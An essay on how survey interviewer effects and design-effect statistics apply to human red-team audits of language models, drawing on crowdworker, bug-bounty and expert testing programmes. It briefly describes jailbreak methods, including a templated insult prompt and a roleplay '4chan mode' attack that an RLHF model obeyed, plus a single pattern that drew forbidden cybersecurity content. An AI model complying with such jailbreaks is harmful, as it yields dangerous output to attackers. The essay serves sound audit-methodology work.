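# Lessons from survey interviewer effects for human-conducted model audits

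## Interviewers, testers and what an audit measures

An interviewer effect is any influence that an individual interviewer has on the data a survey collects. Survey researchers have studied these effects since at least the early 1960s, because a large survey needs many interviewers, and two of them can get different answers from similar people. People who audit AI models now face a similar problem. Companies, governments and research groups ask people, called testers, to converse with a language model or attack it, and then count how often it does something it should not do. Each conversation or attack is one attempt, and a grader (a person or a program) decides whether the model's response counts as a failure. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a failure. A persistent tester can get a higher rate than a bored one from the same model.

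*The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) describes how survey interviewers list the housing units from which a sample is drawn, persuade people to take part, ask the questions and, increasingly, collect blood or saliva. Each task can introduce errors, and West and Blom's research synthesis, *Explaining Interviewer Effects*, sorts the literature by task. Of these tasks, asking questions is the one that resembles a model audit. The accepted method is standardized interviewing, in which the interviewer reads each question exactly as written, records the answer as the respondent gave it, and follows up an unclear answer without hinting at a better one. These rules are meant to make interviewers interchangeable, but they only partly succeed. Interviewers misread questions and ask leading follow-ups, and survey organisations differ widely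 in how they train and monitor their staff.

### Bias and variance

Suppose a survey asks adults how many alcoholic drinks they had last week. The true average is six, and four interviewers each question a random quarter of the sample. If all four read the question in a faintly disapproving tone, respondents understate their drinking and every interviewer records an average of about four. This error is called bias because it shifts every interviewer's results in the same direction.

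Now suppose the interviewers have different habits. One chats and helps people remember drinks they had forgotten, while another hurries and accepts the first number given. Their averages fall on both sides of the true figure. This variance makes the survey's result depend on which interviewers were hired.

| Average drinks reported (true average: 6) | 1st interviewer | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Survey result |
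|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All push the same way | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| They push different ways | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| They push different ways, other staff | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

If all interviewers ask about drinking in the same disapproving tone, adding more of them does not reduce the bias. Comparing the interviewers with one another does not reveal it either, because their results are all biased in the same way. Detecting it requires checking the answers against an outside record, such as alcohol sales. Differences between interviewers do show up in that comparison. The variance they add to the survey's estimate shrinks as the number of interviewers grows, but not when the same interviewers each do more interviews. Survey statisticians measure the size of these differences with the intra-interviewer correlation, the share of total variance that lies between interviewers.

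The same interviewer trait can produce bias or variance. Olson and colleagues note that fixed characteristics such as sex, race or age typically bias estimates. With a mixed staff, though, part of that influence appears as differences between interviewers. In an audit, a team of testers who speak only English creates bias because they will all miss the failures that appear in Thai, while a trick that only one tester knows creates variance.

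### Who audits models

Most human auditing is called red-teaming, a term from military and security practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search a system for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, divides the usual exercise into four steps: organise a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse what they found. In the third step, testers mostly prompt the system by hand or with a program, and they typically read each reply and adapt the next prompt to it.

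Programs now do much of this testing. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, of which only 38 were manual. The time given to testers ranged from half an hour to two weeks. Some exercises were open to anyone, while others called for licensed professionals. Incentives included fixed pay, prize money and appeals to help make AI safe.

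Some testers are crowdworkers. Anthropic recruits them through data-work platforms for adversarial testing and other jobs, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes such a workforce in more detail. Its red team consisted of 127 remote workers across the United States, with varied expertise and qualifications ranging from high school diplomas to PhDs. Each worker attacked ten combinations of system and task, trying to make a model break an instruction that should have taken priority over the worker's own, and refined the attack with each try. In China, *Organization Matters* (2025) drew on interviews with 17 people in or close to red-teaming, including companies' own testers, outsourced testers, and engineers who take on red-teaming tasks.

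A second kind of audit brings in outside specialists, often before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes independent evaluations, reviews of the company's methods, and subject-matter expert probing. It cites work by METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, among others. In the probing exercises, experts tried their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing, then scored how far its guidance would help a novice, so the same person was both tester and grader. Amazon (2025) hired Deloitte to test its Nova models for biological risks and Nemesys Insights to test them for radiological and nuclear ones. Outside testing is not guaranteed. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that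 the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos 5, did not get its successor before launch.

Members of the public also test models at events and competitions. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a pilot, open to all residents, that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence in late 2024. Participants tried to elicit as many violations as they could: harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors or nonsensical itineraries from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. Participants in a later challenge in Singapore looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries. Developers also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the faults they find. Anthropic included a live one in its testing of Claude Sonnet 5 in 2026.

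The last kind looks most like a survey. Anthropic interviews its models about whether they believe they are conscious, how they regard their own training, and what they would object to. For Mythos 5.1, the company used 41 seed questions and ran about 25 interviews on each. On questions about potentially negative aspects of its situation, the model rated its sentiment from 1 to 7. Another model conducted these interviews, with instructions to vary its style and persona. To check for an interviewer effect, Anthropic told some interviewers to lead the conversation in a positive direction and others in a negative one, and the two groups' ratings differed by 0.69 points on average. Researchers also conducted three interviews by hand, in which the model could read internal documents and question a researcher. In those interviews, it gave estimates of 25 to 35 percent for the probability that it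 is a being with moral status. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also published findings from an outside group, Eleos AI Research.

### How far the comparison holds

In a model audit, the tester corresponds to the interviewer, the model to the respondent, the prompt to the question, and the grade to the recorded answer.

The analogy between interviewers and testers is already weak at the grading step. An interviewer who hears "six" writes down six, but a grader has to judge whether a long reply is harmful, and harmfulness can't be observed directly, as *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) points out. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how grading errors can distort a comparison. Two models each truly fail half the time, and a grader grades 80 percent of each model's outputs correctly. Because the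 grader overcounts failures for one model and undercounts them for the other, the expected attack success rates are 60 and 46 percent.

Refusals also mean different things in surveys and audits. A person who declines to answer a survey question leaves missing data, whereas a model that declines a harmful request has usually passed the test. A refusal hides what the tester wants to measure only in tests of what a model can do. For those tests, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports give the number of samples that refusals compromised.

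A larger difference is that auditors can reset a model. People remember an interview, and a survey normally sends one interviewer to each respondent, so differences between interviewers mix with differences between respondents unless the survey assigns the two at random. A model that starts a new conversation without stored memory carries nothing over from the last one, so many testers can question the same model, and each tester can question every model under comparison. Audits can therefore isolate the tester's influence better than most surveys can isolate the interviewer's.

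The testers must all have the same version of the model, but OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) notes that red-teamers may receive several versions during a campaign, some without safeguards. Even after a reset, a model may respond differently to the same prompt, because most systems choose their words partly at random. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1 percent chance of success on each try has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Two testers with identical prompts can therefore get different results simply because one tried more often.

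Testers also write their own questions. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 22 practitioners, describes creating red-team data as highly open-ended work that depends on human judgement about what to include. Anthropic's 2022 exercise, for example, told people to "make the AI behave badly" and left the rest to them. The survey equivalent would be a study in which every interviewer wrote their own questionnaire. In a standardized survey, the interviewer effect comes largely from delivery, including tone, follow-up and pace. In an open-ended audit, it also comes from the tester's choice of topic, strategy and when to give up. This suggests that testers differ more than interviewers do, though that is an inference rather than a measured result.

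Finally, testers may earn more by succeeding, whereas a survey interviewer should have no stake in the answer. In *IH-Challenge*, OpenAI added $30 to a bounty for every worker it assigned to a given system and task, usually $510 in all, and divided the money among those who broke the model. The design rewarded effort on hard tasks, where fewer winners shared the bounty, and discouraged workers from sharing their tricks. By contrast, OpenAI states that its payments to the outside organisations that assess its models never depend on the result. Both arrangements make sense for their purposes, but their results are hard to compare.

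Applying the survey literature to audits is therefore largely inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the premise some direct support, concluding that the composition of a red team and the instructions it receives can significantly influence the outcome. But survey researchers studied people asking other people fixed questions. Their concepts and arithmetic apply wherever several people each contribute many observations, though their numerical estimates do not carry over to audits. Only experiments on models can settle whether a model has any counterpart to a respondent's embarrassment.

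### Estimating a rate and discovering a failure

How much this matters depends on what the audit is for. In a hypothetical audit, ten testers make 50 attempts each on one model. Nine never succeed, but the tenth finds an unusual approach and succeeds ten times, so the attack success rate is 10 out of 500, or 2 percent. The rate would probably be zero if the organisers had recruited someone else instead of the tenth tester, and 4 percent if they had recruited two people like that. The figure is therefore nearly worthless as an estimate of how often the model fails. But if the purpose was to learn whether the model can fail in this way at all, the audit worked because one tester differed from the rest.

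Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate, just as a survival rate in a clinical trial estimates survival in a wider population of patients. They argue that the auditor must specify what counts as success, what distribution of harmful goals the prompts come from, and the conditions of the attack before anyone can compare two rates. By extension, those conditions should include who the attackers are, whether ordinary users, crowdworkers with an afternoon to spare, or specialists with two weeks. Otherwise, there is no defined population of testers over which to average the variation between them.

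Audit results depend just as much on whether successes are counted per task or per attempt. In *IH-Challenge*, testers eventually broke the original model on 36.2 percent of tasks and the retrained one on 11.7 percent. Per attempt, the success rates were 1.5 and 0.4 percent. Testers made about 52 attempts per task against the retrained model and 33 against the original, so the per-task rates partly reflect their persistence.

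Showing that a model can behave badly is less demanding than estimating how often it does. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming from their criticism when it serves as an "existence proof", producing an example of bad behaviour rather than a rate. OpenAI reports that expert testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a single attack pattern that drew forbidden cybersecurity content from GPT-5.5 on every malicious query they tried. That finding would have been just as serious if every other tester had failed.

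The two aims also differ in how much a clean result shows. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test of 520 prompts should shift the odds between the hypothesis that a model fails at a given rate and the hypothesis that it fails half as often. If the higher rate is one in a hundred, a run with no failures shifts the odds almost fourteenfold towards the lower rate. If the higher rate is one in ten thousand, a run with no failures is very weak evidence, shifting the odds by less than 3 percent, while a single failure nearly doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate.

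Better testers can make an audit stronger evidence of whether a model is safe, within limits. If a campaign would break an unsafe model nine times out of ten and a safe one only once in ten, then in Kaur's framework a single campaign that fails to break the model shifts the odds ninefold toward its being safe. A campaign that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence of whether a model is safe, however high its success rate. An organiser who wants to discover failures therefore has reason to recruit testers who differ from one another, let them follow their own ideas and perhaps pay them for results. The same choices make a failure rate less reliable for comparison with last year's. Participants in the 2024 public pilot tried to find as many violations as possible, so their tally is a poor measure of how often an ordinary person planning a week of meals would receive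 dangerous advice.

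## How answers cluster by interviewer

Attempts by the same tester tend to resemble one another, so 1,000 attempts by 20 people usually carry less information than 1,000 attempts by 1,000 people. Audits that estimate a failure rate usually report the number of attempts, and readers may treat each one as a separate piece of evidence. Survey statisticians worked out decades ago how to calculate the loss of information for interviews, and the same method applies to testers.

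### The intra-interviewer correlation

A simple model splits each recorded answer into three parts:

answer = overall average + interviewer's shift + remainder

The shift is the amount by which one interviewer's answers tend to run above or below the overall average. The remainder is everything else, mostly real differences between respondents. Write B for the variance of the shifts (the between-interviewer variance) and W for the variance of the remainders (the within-interviewer variance). The intra-interviewer correlation, whose classic form comes from the statistician Leslie Kish (1962), is B as a share of the total:

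ρ = B / (B + W)

The 1998 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, asked people to name their good friends. Marsden (2001), in *Interviewer Effects in Measuring Network Size Using a Single Name Generator*, estimated that the variance in the number of names was 0.502 between interviewers and 2.771 within interviewers. That makes ρ, the between-interviewer share of the total variance, 0.502 / 3.273, or 0.153.

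ρ is also the correlation between two answers that one interviewer collected. Both answers contain that interviewer's shift, so their covariance is B, and dividing by the total variance gives ρ. If ρ is zero, knowing who asked the question does not help predict the answer, though the interviewers could still share a bias. If ρ is 1, each interviewer records the same answer from every respondent, and answers differ only between interviewers. Schnell and Kreuter (2005) point out in *Separating interviewer and sampling point effects* that ρ has to be calculated separately for every question. An auditor would likewise need a separate value for each kind of failure.

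### From the correlation to the design effect

Suppose k interviewers conduct m interviews each, giving n = km answers, and each answer has total variance V. The survey's estimate is the sum of the answers divided by n. The variance of a sum equals the variances of its terms plus the covariances of all the pairs, counting each pair twice.

The n variances add up to nV. Each answer shares its interviewer with m − 1 others, and each of those pairs has covariance ρV, so together they contribute n(m − 1)ρV. Answers from different interviewers are independent in this model and contribute nothing. The sum therefore has variance nV[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n², which gives:

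variance of the mean = (V / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

V / n is the variance for n independent answers. The term in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering raises the variance. CCSG's *Appendix A (Interviewer Design Effect)*, part of a University of Michigan handbook on cross-cultural surveys, defines it relative to a survey in which every respondent has a different interviewer. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would give the same precision.

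Olson and colleagues use a ρ of 0.02 and 50 interviews per interviewer as their standard case. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so the variance almost doubles. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, rises by about 40 percent.

Interviewers can double the variance of an average even when they account for only a fiftieth of V, the variance of single answers. Differences between respondents average out over an interviewer's workload, while the interviewer's shift stays the same in every interview. After 50 interviews, the respondents' contribution to the variance of that interviewer's average has shrunk from 0.98V to 0.98V / 50, or about 0.02V, while the interviewer's contribution is still 0.02V.

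A larger ρ has the same effect with far fewer interviews. The interviewers in Marsden's data averaged just under 7.5 interviews each, which is enough to double the variance with a ρ of 0.153.

Interviewers rarely have equal workloads. One who conducts m interviews contributes m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so interviewers with long lists contribute far more than their share. The design effect then becomes:

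1 + (Σm² / Σm − 1)ρ

If m is the number of interviews an interviewer conducts and Σ is a sum over all interviewers, the ratio Σm² / Σm is the expected workload of the interviewer who collected a randomly chosen answer. It equals the ordinary average workload when everyone does the same number of interviews, and exceeds it otherwise.

### What this does to an audit

Suppose 20 testers make 50 attempts each on one model and succeed in 10 percent of them. The values of ρ in the table are illustrative and were not measured in audits.

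| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% margin around a 10% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1,000 | ±1.9 points |
| 0.02 | 1.98 | 505 | ±2.6 points |
| 0.10 | 5.90 | 169 | ±4.5 points |
| 0.25 | 13.25 | 75 | ±6.8 points |

An auditor who ignored clustering by tester would report the margin in the top row whatever the true ρ. At a ρ of 0.25, a second model with a 5 percent success rate might be no safer than the first, even though the difference looks clear from the naive margins.

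More attempts by the same testers add little to the effective sample size. At a ρ of 0.10, a further 1,000 attempts by the same 20 people raise it only from 169 to 183, and it can never exceed the number of testers divided by ρ, which here is 200. Spreading the original 1,000 attempts over 40 testers raises it to 294. *Interviewer Recruitment, Selection, and Training* (Alcser, Clemens and colleagues, 2016) applies the same reasoning, counting smaller workloads among the advantages of hiring many local interviewers. CCSG warns that interviewer variance may go up if the cost of extra staff forces cuts in training or supervision. If an audit has only a handful of experts, adding novices also changes the population of attackers to which the success rate refers.

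Uneven workloads reduce the effective sample size more than the average workload suggests. If four testers make 170 attempts each and the other 16 make 20 each, the total is still 1,000 and the plain average still 50. But Σm² / Σm is 122, and at a ρ of 0.02 the effective sample size falls from 505 with equal workloads to 292. Public events and bounties seem especially exposed to this problem because participants decide for themselves how long to continue.

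The earlier hypothetical audit, in which nine of ten testers never succeeded and the tenth succeeded in 10 of 50 attempts, is a more extreme case. The usual estimate compares the spread of the testers' success rates with the spread expected by chance. It gives a ρ of about 0.18 and a design effect of 10, so the 500 attempts provide about as much information as 50 independent ones. Even 50 is an overestimate, because the whole calculation depends on one tester's successes.

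Clustering can also distort the apparent relationship between two measurements. Beullens and Loosveldt (2016), in *Interviewer Effects in the European Social Survey*, give a made-up example about calorie intake and body mass index. One interviewer tends to get high answers to both questions and another tends to get low answers to both, so the two measures look more closely related than they are when an analyst pools the interviews. They then examined 48 items from the real survey in 36 countries and found that ignoring interviewers made standard errors too small and relationships look too strong. In an audit, a tester who writes long prompts might also be unusually persistent. Pooled results would then make long prompts appear to cause failures that were due to the tester's persistence.

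Survey researchers have long known that answers cluster by interviewer, but the people who use their data mostly ignore it. Beullens and Loosveldt searched 221 journal articles from 2013 that analysed the European Social Survey. The word "interviewer" appeared in 13 of them, and none of those 13 used it to refer to interviewer effects.

### How large the correlation is in surveys

In most surveys ρ is small. Olson and colleagues report published values from 0.001 to 0.20 or more, with medians typically below 0.02. In *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys*, Groves and Magilavy (1986) analysed nine surveys that the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center conducted over six years. Marsden reports that these surveys covered 297 indicators, with an average ρ of 0.01, although a few items reached 0.17.

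Face-to-face interviewers seem to differ from one another more than telephone interviewers do. In *Investigating Mode Effects in Interviewer Variances Using Two Representative Multi-mode Surveys*, Yu, Elliott and Raghunathan (2024) cite older ranges of 0.005 to 0.102 for face-to-face surveys and 0.0018 to 0.0184 for telephone surveys run from one central site, where supervisors can watch the staff more closely. The telephone range presumably describes averages over many questions, since single items went much higher. But those figures mostly come from different surveys with different questions. When Yu and colleagues compared the two methods within the same survey, they found a significant difference in interviewer variance on only one of twelve items in Jordan and three of eighteen in a study of older Americans. The Jordanian survey had only 31 face-to-face interviewers and 13 telephone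 interviewers, so it could easily have missed real differences.

A lower ρ does not guarantee a more precise survey. The Jordanian telephone interviewers averaged about 93 interviews each, compared with 38 for the face-to-face interviewers. If ρ were 0.01 by telephone and 0.02 in person, the telephone survey would still have the larger design effect, 1.92 compared with 1.75.

The range across countries is wider. Beullens and Loosveldt found that most published values lie between 0 and 0.05, but that internal reports on the European Social Survey had repeatedly shown much higher values in some countries. *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting*, a study of household surveys in Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and the Indian state of Rajasthan, reviews earlier work on questions about contraceptive use. In that work, interviewers accounted for about 1 percent of the variance in Indonesia and the Philippines,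 but for between 3 and 25 percent in Kenya and Malawi. The topic was the same, so a ρ measured in one country is a poor guide to another.

Groves and Magilavy's estimates of interviewer effects differed little between open questions, which people answer in their own words, and closed ones, or between factual and attitudinal questions. They found little support for what survey researchers have long suspected, that the effects are largest for questions that leave the interviewer something to do: attitude questions, sensitive or complicated questions, and open questions.

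In a later and much larger study, *What Types of Survey Questions are Prone to Interviewer Effects?*, Stefkovics, Batiz and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion. They compared 29,330 intra-interviewer correlations for 984 questions, from 28 countries and ten waves of the European Social Survey. They coded each question's features by hand and found that these features explained a significant part of the variation in the correlations. Attitude and other non-factual questions were especially prone to interviewer effects, as were questions late in the interview and those with showcards, the printed lists of options that an interviewer hands to the respondent.

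The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. The European interviews took place face to face, where interviewers have more freedom, supervisors see less, and showcards can be used, unlike by telephone. The newer study also had about a hundred times as many estimates, so it could detect differences that the older one would have missed. If the European pattern carries over to audits, open-ended attacks should have a higher ρ than a fixed list of prompts with clear right answers, but this analogy provides no numerical estimate.

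### Why a single estimate is unreliable

Groves and Magilavy also found that estimates of ρ are unstable in surveys with 30 to 40 interviewers, the usual number in the surveys they studied. They concluded that this instability cast doubt on earlier studies, many of which relied on a single survey.

Estimates of ρ are unstable because they rely on averages from a small number of interviewers, and those averages can differ mostly by chance. Suppose 35 interviewers conduct 50 interviews each, on a question with a true ρ of 0.01 and a total variance of 1. The interviewers themselves add a variance of 0.01 to their averages. Because each interviewer spoke to a different 50 people, chance adds another 0.99 / 50, or about 0.02, which is two-thirds of the variance among the averages. A researcher can subtract the expected chance variance to estimate the interviewers' contribution, but a variance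 calculated from only 35 averages is uncertain by about 24 percent.

The resulting standard error for ρ is about 0.007, nearly as large as ρ itself. Repeated surveys would produce estimates from zero to 0.024, and so design effects from 1 to 2.2. Sometimes the averages lie closer together than expected by chance, and the subtraction gives a negative number. CCSG notes that researchers usually treat this as zero. An estimate of zero from one survey is thus weak evidence that its interviewers were interchangeable.

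More interviews per interviewer would reduce the part of the spread due to chance, but the estimate would still be based on 35 interviewers. Groves and Magilavy instead pooled their estimates over many questions and all nine surveys, and their pooled values were somewhat smaller than those in the earlier literature.

Most audits have fewer people to work with. With 20 testers, 50 attempts each and a true ρ of 0.10, the estimate would typically fall between about 0.025 and 0.175, so the auditor could put the effective sample size anywhere from 100 to 450. This calculation assumes that testers' abilities follow a bell curve. If a few people have most of the successes, the estimate depends mainly on whether the organisers happened to recruit them. In the hypothetical audit with one successful tester, leaving that person out reduces the estimated ρ from 0.18 to zero. An organisation that runs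 many audits could pool its estimates, as Groves and Magilavy did, if it records which tester made each attempt.

### Where the correlation comes from

Answers cluster by interviewer only when an interviewer has a habit that others lack. Careless interviewing does not by itself raise ρ, because an interviewer who stumbles over a different word each time adds noise to single answers, and most of that noise averages out.

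Some of these habits concern wording. If one interviewer always drops a clause that another always reads, the two are in effect asking different questions. Groves and Magilavy found that interviewer effects fell slightly when telephone interviewers worked from a computer system, and fell further after changes in interviewing technique. At least part of ρ therefore depends on how interviewers do the job.

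Marsden's study of a question about friends gives more specific evidence on probing, the follow-up after an incomplete answer. Interviewers had to ask "Is there anyone else?" once after the respondent stopped naming people. A separate random sample got a simpler question, "About how many good friends do you have?", which leaves little room for probing. Its ρ was between 0.04 and 0.05, against 0.153 for the list of names. When asking for names, three interviewers got none from anyone they questioned, while another got more than five from every respondent. Some of these extremes arose because the interviewer questioned very few people. After Marsden adjusted for this, an interviewer at the 25th percentile averaged 3.0 friends per respondent and one at the 75th averaged 3.7.

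The friends question resembles red-teaming more than most survey questions do, because the result depends on how often the interviewer or tester asks for more. Groves and Magilavy observed that interviewers differ more in how many answers they get to an open question than in what those answers are about. By analogy, testers may differ more in how many failures they find than in which kinds they find, though survey data cannot show whether they do.

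Recording is another source of clustering. Interviewers who have to summarise a long answer or fit it into a category may each do so in their own consistent way. CCSG also lists coders, editors and supervisors as causes of correlated errors.

Interviewers also differ in whom they interview. In the Jordanian survey, men made up half of the face-to-face sample, but the share varied between interviewers with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. If each interviewer had questioned a random group of 38 people, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 8 points. Misreading a question can't change a respondent's sex, so the interviewers must have been talking to different kinds of people, because of where they worked, who was at home, who agreed to take part or how the organisation divided the work.

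The effects of location and interviewer are hard to separate. To save on travel, survey organisations usually give interviewers addresses in one area. *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes* reports that in a quarter of the countries it examined from the European Social Survey, the average interviewer worked in at most 1.017 regions. If people in one town are more religious than people in the next, their answers will cluster by interviewer even if the interviewers don't influence them. Beullens and Loosveldt explain that adjusting statistically for area is an imperfect remedy. Some local differences can still be attributed to interviewers, and the adjustment can also remove real interviewer effects, since interviewers in one place may have the same training and accent. Random assignment avoids the problem, but few national surveys will pay for it.

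### Recruitment or measurement

Even random assignment does not ensure that interviewers question similar people, because some people on each list will refuse or never answer. A researcher needs to know the true answers, including those of people who never took part, to separate the effect of recruitment from the effect of questioning.

West and Olson (2010), in *How Much of Interviewer Variance Is Really Nonresponse Error Variance?*, used a telephone survey of people drawn from divorce records, which contained the true values. The assignment of cases to interviewers was close to random. As an invented example, suppose the people on one interviewer's list divorced 60 months ago on average. Those who agree to an interview divorced 54 months ago on average, but they report 57. The interviewer's result is 3 months too low because recruitment lowered it by 6 and misreporting raised it by 3. By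 calculating both errors for each interviewer, a researcher can see which varies more between interviewers.

West and Olson found that when interviewers' results differed substantially, the cause could be that they had persuaded different kinds of people to take part. Respondents questioned by the same interviewer can therefore give similar answers even if the interviewer did not influence what they said.

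In a later experiment in Germany, recruitment mattered less. Researchers drew a national sample of employed people from official records and randomly assigned them to interviewers. They also randomly assigned each interviewer either to follow the standardized method or to explain questions in their own words. *Nonresponse and Measurement Error Variance among Interviewers in Standardized and Conversational Interviewing* reports that recruitment produced differences between interviewers on some measures, especially respondents' ages in the group that explained questions freely, but that errors in the answers tended to matter more. The two findings can both be right, because the German interviewers worked face to face and asked deliberately difficult questions, which gave them more chances to influence the answers. Together, the findings show that a published ρ reflects recruitment as well as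 how interviewers ask questions, and that the share due to recruitment varies from survey to survey.

### Which sources remain when the respondent is a model

Testers who use the same version of a model all question the same respondent, so model audits have no recruitment in the survey sense and no differences between neighbourhoods.

But selection can return in other ways. Testers who pick their own targets may pick easy ones, and testers who submit only their promising conversations leave failed attempts out of the count, much as people who refuse an interview are missing from an interviewer's data. If organisers assign the tasks, differences in difficulty will look like differences in skill unless the assignment is random or everyone gets the same tasks. In OpenAI's *IH-Challenge*, each worker attacked ten combinations of system and task, so a low success rate could reflect a weak attacker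 or a hard set of combinations.

The other sources all have counterparts in audits, and most leave testers more room to differ than survey interviewers have, since testers usually write their own prompts. Their follow-ups can run for dozens of turns, and no rule limits them to one neutral probe. Recording matters most when testers grade their own attempts. If separate graders mark them, attempts will also cluster by grader whenever one person marks a whole batch. A tester whose work all goes to one strict grader will then look less skilled than they are.

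Audits also have a source of clustering that surveys lack, because a tester who finds a prompt that works can send it again in a new conversation. If the model always gave the same reply, the repeats would add nothing to the first result. Replies usually vary, so the repeats give some information about how reliably that prompt works, but almost none about what a different tester would have found. The value of ρ in an audit therefore depends partly on whether ten runs of one prompt count as ten attempts or as one.

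## How much red-team results depend on the tester and the grader

Nobody appears to have published an intra-tester correlation from a model audit, so the audit examples above used invented values of ρ. The direct evidence on testers comes from one large crowdworker study, some public contests, two experiments on how to pay testers, and a cybersecurity exercise in which researchers calculated a between-person share. Graders are easier to study because several of them can judge the same transcript.

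### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) analysed 38,961 attacks that 324 American crowdworkers made on Anthropic's models between November 2021 and June 2022. Each worker talked to an unidentified model, usually for one to four turns. At every turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

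The study compared four kinds of model in three sizes: a plain language model, one prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, one that used a program to filter its draft replies for harm (rejection sampling), and one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The largest had 52 billion parameters. The models and their failure rates are now out of date, but the differences between the people who attacked them are still informative, although a harder target might widen or narrow the gap between good and poor testers.

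About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks. Anthropic paid most workers for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some of them used templates. One template asked for an insulting term for X that starts with Y, so a worker could produce a new attack by changing a word and a letter.

To compare the workers' skill, Ganguli and colleagues fitted a linear mixed model, a regression that gives each worker a separate intercept. This intercept corresponds to the interviewer's shift in the earlier formula. A program scored how harmless each reply was, and the lowest score in each conversation was the outcome. Some workers were particularly effective at drawing out harmful replies. The researchers did not report the variance of the intercepts, which an estimate of ρ requires. They also couldn't check whether workers' backgrounds explained the difference, because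 they had collected the data anonymously.

A few of Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found successful kinds of attack that are missing from the released data, which contains tens of thousands of attacks by 324 paid crowdworkers. In one of these, the tester asks the model to play a malevolent character, for example by entering "4chan mode", and the RLHF model complied. The crowdworkers also never asked for harmful computer code, although the models' training data included Python programs.

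### What the attacks are worth as a sample

If we assume for simplicity that attacks were split evenly among the 50 prolific workers, and evenly among the other 274, each prolific worker made about 623 attacks and each of the others about 28. A randomly chosen attack then comes from a worker who made, on average, about 504 attacks, four times the average of 120 per worker. If ρ were 0.02, a typical value for a survey question, the design effect would be 11, and the 38,961 attacks would estimate an overall failure rate about as precisely as 3,500 independent ones.

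| Assumed ρ | Effective attacks if all 324 workers had been equally busy | Effective attacks with 50 workers making 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 24,400 | 11,100 |
| 0.02 | 11,500 | 3,500 |
| 0.10 | 3,000 | 760 |

Workloads surely also varied within both groups, which would lower the values in the right-hand column further. Workers rated about 35 percent of all attacks as successful. The 95 percent margin of error is ±0.5 percentage points if every attack is treated as independent, ±1.6 points at a ρ of 0.02, and ±3.4 points at a ρ of 0.10.

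An error of 3.4 points may be tolerable, but Anthropic could have had a smaller one with much less work. At a ρ of 0.10, a thousand workers making eight attacks each would have produced 8,000 attacks, equivalent to 4,700 independent ones.

Anyone can estimate ρ for these crowdworkers, because Anthropic released the attacks with an anonymous number for each worker, from 0 to 318. The analyst would first need to choose a measure of success. A worker's own rating reflects both skill at attacking and leniency in grading, while the program's score leaves out the worker's opinion. The regression would need to control for which model each worker faced, and the analyst should calculate ρ with and without the template attacks. The estimate would describe crowdworkers paid by the set in 2022. Specialists with two weeks and a research budget might vary more or less than these workers did.

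### Why the comparison between models held

Ganguli and colleagues worried that skilled workers might have attacked some models more than others, so they repeated their analysis with an intercept for each worker and adjustments for how harmful the worker's stated plan was and which platform had supplied the worker. They report that the main results held, though they did not print the adjusted figures. RLHF models still became harder to attack as they got larger, and the other kinds of model still showed no such trend.

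Even when testers differ greatly, the comparison between models can be unaffected if each tester makes a similar share of the attacks on every model. For example, a worker whose success rate is 20 points above average on every model, and who makes 2 percent of the attacks on each of two models, raises both failure rates by 0.4 points and leaves the difference between them unchanged. If the same worker made 6 percent of the attacks on one model and 2 percent on the other, the rates would rise by 1.2 and 0.4 points, creating a false difference of 0.8 points. Anthropic assigned workers to models at random, which tends to keep the shares similar, and the regression corrects for the remaining imbalance.

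The figure of 3,500 therefore applies to an overall failure rate. When the same people attack two models in similar proportions, most of the tester effects common to both models' results cancel when one failure rate is subtracted from the other, so the comparison is much more precise than the design effect suggests.

The result could still be wrong because the regression gave each worker a single intercept, which assumes that a good attacker has the same advantage against every model. The roleplay attack is a counterexample. It exploited the helpfulness trained into the RLHF model, so a worker who knew the trick would have had a larger advantage against that model than against the others.

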